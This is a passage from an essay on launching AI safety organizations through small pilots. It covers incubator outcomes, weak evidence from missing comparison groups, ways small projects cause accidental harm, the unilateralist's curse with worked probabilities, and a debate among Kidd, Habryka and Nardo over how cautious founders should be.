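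In mid-2026 Lamerton was still recruiting a founding team and, with Kwon, offering to supervise researchers on the same topic at MATS. Formation Research has been slow to start as an organization but has done well as a research project, and BlueDot's £4,000 looks well spent. Lamerton also left the conceptual work to people who did it better, which is the sort of decision a pilot should lead to. That decision came from talking to others in the field, not from a pass mark. It is unclear whether Lamerton would have reached the same research sooner by taking a job at an existing organization. An incubator that measured its results after eight weeks would have recorded a new organization working on lock-in and missed nearly everything that mattered later.

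### How far to trust the results

None of these results compare participants with similar people who went without help. Catalyze could do this cheaply with a short survey, a year later, of applicants who narrowly missed a place, asking whether they had founded something anyway. It turned down most of its 200 or more applicants, and those who narrowly missed out were probably much like those who got in. The comparison would be rough, because with 20 people in each group, even a gap between 60% and 30% would be borderline statistically significant. Pooling several cohorts would help.

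The record has no comparison group, so selection could account for much of it. Before joining Catalyze, Dhyani had worked as an engineer at Meta and Amazon and completed MATS, and Thibodeau had already founded something. BlueDot looks for people who already know the field, have a possible co-founder and are ready to leave their jobs if the week goes well. Many of these people might have started an organization without any programme.

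The lack of reported failures is a bigger problem. About a third of the firms in the Camuffo trials quit, yet the AI safety programmes mostly publish lists of what they launched. BlueDot wrote candidly about its first week, but it described its own mistakes, not a founder closing a project. Incubators need donors and applicants, so they have little reason to advertise closures, and a founder looking for the next job has even less. As a result, two teams can each spend three months learning that the same idea doesn't work.

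GovAI could publish its entrepreneurs' reasons whenever they decide not to launch, and EA Funds could do the same in its quarterly reports. Until then, anyone choosing between programmes can ask each one how many projects from its last cohort have stopped, and whether one of those founders would talk to them.

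## How a small project can do harm, and how much caution that calls for

A pilot can hurt people who had nothing to do with it. *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse*, an article from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours (first version by Wiblin and Lempel, 2018), explains how. It judges projects by their counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens with a project and what would have happened without it. In its example, a first-year medical student gives first aid to an injured pedestrian. A passer-by who was about to call an ambulance sees that someone has taken charge and doesn't call. The student has helped, but the pedestrian might have been better off with the ambulance. Similarly, two volunteers could announce a database of AI incidents and cause a better-equipped team to drop its plan for one.

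Such accidents do the most damage in a young field with weak feedback and an unsettled reputation. 80,000 Hours considers global health relatively safe because the field is large and respected and its results are often measurable. AI policy and strategy may be the riskiest area it recommends. People still dispute whether the problem is real, and opponents can use one group's mistakes against the whole field. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), a hostile campaign report, likens the field to what it calls the censorship industry. Part of its case is that one researcher once wanted special restrictions on Donald Trump and that the head of an organization that tests AI models has supported open borders.

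### Which harms shrink with the project

80,000 Hours lists six routes to accidental harm, and keeping a project small helps with some much more than others. It helps most with diverted resources, meaning money and staff that would have done more good elsewhere. A six-week pilot costing $25,000 can't divert much. But reading even a small application takes up grantmakers' time, which Coefficient Giving says is its main constraint.

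New groups also make coordination harder, because everyone else has to keep track of what they are doing and learn whether to trust them. A two-person pilot adds less of this work than an organization of twenty, but ten separate two-person pilots may well add more.

The most obvious way a small project can do harm is through poor judgement. In its early days, 80,000 Hours hired too quickly, promoted itself before it had a service that people clearly wanted, and took on too many things. Most of these errors only slowed it down, and a founder who stays small for a few months would avoid the first and probably the third. But staying small doesn't prevent every error. Someone who publicizes a new technology's potential as a weapon to alert policymakers may also alert would-be attackers. A founder testing whether AI models help with such weapons could make this mistake in one evening by posting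 the prompts that worked, and couldn't undo it by closing the pilot.

Training programmes can do harm that is harder to notice. A commenter on Ryan Kidd's essay about founders helped recruit people to AI safety at workshops between 2018 and 2020. The commenter's clearest effect on any participant was that one left a job outside machine learning to help make OpenAI's models more capable. The commenter still guesses that the workshops did more good than harm. A course for twelve people will produce fewer such cases than a course for a thousand, but its founder is unlikely to hear about them before deciding whether to expand.

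Small projects are safer for a field's reputation as long as they attract little attention. The largest failures do the most damage, as when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and hurt the causes its founder had supported. But a founder can also do damage by pitching to donors privately, and in a specialty with ten serious donors, could pitch to all of them within two weeks. 80,000 Hours imagines someone pitching a new idea to every interested millionaire before thinking through the objections. The donors say no, and are then less willing to meet the next person with a similar plan.

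A small organization can also lock a field into a poor choice. When 80,000 Hours was new, it promoted "earning to give", or taking a well-paid job in order to donate. It wasn't confident that this was the best option, but the idea brought easy publicity. Many people still think earning to give is its main recommendation, despite several corrections, because journalists draw on earlier articles and an organization's first message attracts supporters who agree with it. The name and first press interview of a low-budget pilot can have the same effect.

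A project can discourage others from work they would have done, known as crowding out, as soon as it is announced and before it has spent anything. 80,000 Hours believes that announcing its career research delayed others in effective altruism from starting something similar. It has also heard from several people who decided not to start a local group because one already existed, and the existing group then became neglected or inactive. Pilots carry a particular risk of crowding out because founders are supposed to stop many of them. If a founder announces a pilot and later closes it without telling anyone, others may keep avoiding a topic that nobody is working on.

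Kidd is less worried about duplication. If demand was high, he would be surprised if a technology founder gave up because a similar company existed. He counts only three or four decent-sized organizations that test AI models for dangerous abilities, and thinks there is plenty of room for more. He is probably right about work on that scale, but a narrow project seems more likely to crowd out others. For example, funders may support only one AI policy institute in a small country.

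### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that a group of well-meaning, unbiased people can start too many harmful projects when any one member can act alone. Suppose ten people could each start a project whose true value is −1, so everyone would be better off without it. Each person estimates the value with an independent, normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 1. Each person then has a 16% chance of making an error above +1 and thinking the project is good.

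The chance that all ten avoid this mistake is 0.8413¹⁰, or about 18%. So there is an 82% chance that at least one person thinks the project is good and starts it. Whether the project starts depends on the person who overestimates it most. Bostrom and colleagues suggest, as one remedy, a majority vote among the people who could act. The chance that six or more of the ten favour the project is about 0.2%.

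| True value | Errors | Starts if one person is enough | Starts if six of ten must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | independent | 82% | 0.2% |
| −1 | half shared | 54% | 8% |
| +1 | independent | nearly 100% | 99% |

In the second row, half the variance in each person's error comes from a shared source, such as an influential essay they have all read. A vote then offers much less protection. This row is probably closer to AI safety, where many people read the same forums and seek advice from the same researchers. A founder will learn more from three advisers with different backgrounds than from ten who work in the same office.

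Requiring everyone to agree would also be a mistake. If any of the ten could veto a project worth +1, it would start only 18% of the time, which Bostrom and colleagues count as the same problem in reverse. They also note that the curse is milder when people can undo the action. It therefore matters little for briefings a founder writes by hand for eight offices, but a great deal for publishing a dangerous discovery.

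If founders can't consult the others who could start the project, they can require a higher estimate of its value before going ahead. Bostrom and colleagues give an example in which good and bad projects are equally common and four people could act. Each should go ahead only if they estimate the project's value at 1 or more, instead of anything above zero. Founders who compare several ideas should also lower their estimate of the top one, since it may rank first partly because they overestimated it.

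The case against this caution comes from history. Bostrom and colleagues concede that people who defied their contemporaries often started what we now regard as progress, and that a rule of conformity might not have improved matters overall. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* goes further, arguing that loyalty, fear of punishment and the difficulty of finding better methods already hold most people back. One of its heroes is Ignaz Semmelweis, who realised in 1847 that doctors could save patients by washing their hands. 80,000 Hours uses him as a warning, because he lost his position through miscommunication and hospital politics, and his colleagues abandoned the practice. Both readings seem fair. Semmelweis was right to try handwashing on his own unit, where he could show that it worked, but he needed other doctors' cooperation for it to last.

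### Adding harm to the calculation

In the earlier worked example, a pilot costing $25,000 had a net value of $63,000. Suppose it also has a 2% chance of doing $5 million worth of harm to the field. The expected loss is 0.02 × $5 million = $100,000, which lowers the pilot's net value to −$37,000. The pilot breaks even when the chance of harm is about 1.3%.

The result changes if only the full project can do the damage. The founder launches only after a pass, which happens 38% of the time, so the expected loss is 38 and the plan is still worth +25. A pilot still makes sense if the danger comes from rapid hiring or a national campaign, but if it comes from the first announcement, the founder should change the pilot or drop it.

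The 2% and the 5,000 are invented. Founders will rarely be able to estimate either number well, but they can usually reduce the risk more easily than they can measure it.

### Safeguards

The easiest precaution is to ask who else is planning the same thing. If someone is, the founder can offer to merge the projects or help with theirs. Established organizations can help by publishing what they have left for others. *Things CEA is not doing*, from the Centre for Effective Altruism, lists areas such as recruiting mid-career professionals and fundraising. In it, CEA also offers to tell prospective founders about similar projects. In the comments, a founder called Ozzie says that learning to run a nonprofit was a major distraction and that leading a department in an existing one would have been preferable. Ozzie adds that an organization can replace a product manager much more easily than it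 can remove a founder.

Publicity can usually wait until there is a result. keesbrinkmans and the other organizers advertised the San Francisco co-founding sprint widely at the start, so a cancellation would have been public too.

The founder should still tell anyone who might otherwise start the same project about the pilot and when it will end. For example, the founder could write that they are testing the idea until 30 April and will send the results that week. Other teams can then decide whether to wait or go ahead, without having to guess in June whether the pilot is still running.

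When advisers object, the founder needs to know whether they think the idea is weak or harmful. 80,000 Hours recommends dropping a project if a significant minority of informed people expect it to do significant harm, but not just because some of them find it unexciting. The ten-person model supports this distinction. Suppose three objectors are enough to stop a project. If everyone who values the project below zero counts as an objector, this rule blocks 20% of projects truly worth +1. If only people who value it below −1 count, the rule blocks about 0.1% of those projects and still stops about 95% of projects worth −1. These figures would be worse if advisers shared the same errors, but it would still help to ask each adviser whether they think the project is weak or harmful.

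80,000 Hours also generally advises people to work in a field for at least one to three years, or longer in very technical areas, before leading higher-stakes or independent projects. It allows exceptions for emergencies such as COVID-19, and a founder who expects transformative AI in four years may think this is an emergency too. But 80,000 Hours says in the same article that a few university events need little vetting, while a campaign to change government policy needs a lot. A newcomer could run a six-week evening course this spring and leave the policy campaign to someone more experienced, or find an experienced co-founder.

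### The dispute over founders' caution

Kidd thinks the field has been too cautious. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, he argues that people drawn to AI safety tend to be sceptical and averse to risk, unlike typical company founders, and that funders have sometimes deliberately slowed the growth of young organizations. Cleo Nardo replied in the comments that AI safety founders should be risk-averse. Investors can back risky start-ups because they can't lose more than they put in, but the harm from a project that makes an AI catastrophe more likely has no such limit.

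Suppose an investor puts 1 into each of ten start-ups. Nine lose everything and the tenth makes a profit of 20, so the investor gains 11. If one of the nine failures instead causes damage of 20, the total becomes −8, and backing more projects of the same kind adds to the loss. A pilot can prevent some of this damage, but only when the harm grows with the project.

Kidd replied that most AI safety start-ups would struggle to do significant harm, especially harm that outweighed their expected benefits, because so much effort across the economy already goes into making AI more capable. He made exceptions for a new frontier AI company or a toxic advocacy group, and perhaps for Mechanize and Calaveras, which make training material for AI models. Those were the only two such companies he knew of that had come out of AI safety, compared with about 150 organizations that promote it.

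Two such companies alongside 150 others is about 1.3%, the same as the break-even rate in the invented example. The disagreement is therefore less about how often founders do harm than about how much harm the worst ones do and who counts as an AI safety founder. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind the forum LessWrong, named the founders of Anthropic, OpenAI and arguably DeepMind as the central examples, whereas Kidd listed groups such as Redwood and METR. Habryka thinks the rapid growth of the frontier companies is bad for the world. Anyone who agrees and counts those companies could conclude that founding one of them did more harm than 150 modest successes did good.

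Habryka also wants more people to start organizations, but he argues that no market corrects AI safety founders who lack strategic judgement. He expects many young people encouraged to found something will build training environments loosely related to safety and sell them to large AI companies. He guesses that this mostly makes things worse, though he isn't confident. Another commenter thinks such work does more good than harm, because it can teach models to lie less and make real misbehaviour easier to spot. Habryka replies that most of these environments would just make models more capable.

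This is a harder problem for a pilot than the missing feedback Neel Nanda warns about, because the feedback here could be misleading. An AI company might gladly pay for the training environments, and the founder would count the pilot as a success even if the product does harm. Counting how many advisers support the project wouldn't settle this either if experienced people disagree about whether the product helps or harms.

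Habryka proposes that founders publish their strategic thinking or spend a substantial period learning from someone who does. Kidd doesn't think founders need to publish original research or write on forums, but he strongly supports posting a pitch or theory of change for discussion. So both should accept a written argument that others can criticize before the founder signs a customer. If the plan involves sensitive information, the founder can share it with a few trusted people instead of posting it.

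They also disagree about a harm that may appear only after a project grows. Habryka argued that as a field attracts more people, those it turns away learn to game its selection process, which makes good candidates harder to recognize. Kidd replied that he had felt little of this pressure at MATS, where the acceptance rate fell from 33% in 2022 to 4.3% in 2025 and measures of technical ability kept rising. Habryka answered that his theory predicts falling acceptance rates, and that many recent participants seemed to know little about why AI might be dangerous. Another commenter suggested that the earliest cohorts drew on people who had cared about AI safety for years. If so, the first twelve students in a pilot will be unusually committed, and their success will be weak evidence of how the next hundred will do.

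Hobbhahn's case for more organizations assumed that little would be lost if most of them failed. That assumption is reasonable for projects that close quietly, and Kidd is probably right that most AI safety pilots can't do much damage. Nardo's argument matters for the few pilots that handle dangerous information, campaign in public or help AI companies build stronger models.

Warnings can also do harm. One of 80,000 Hours' biggest concerns about its article is that it may discourage people from starting valuable projects. The organization expects cautious readers, who need the advice least, to take it most seriously. If reckless founders ignore it, a general call for caution could leave the field with fewer founders and a higher proportion of reckless ones. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* recommends arguing from specific harms instead. For example, if an adviser says "don't publish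 those prompts", the founder can fix that problem and go ahead with the rest of the pilot.
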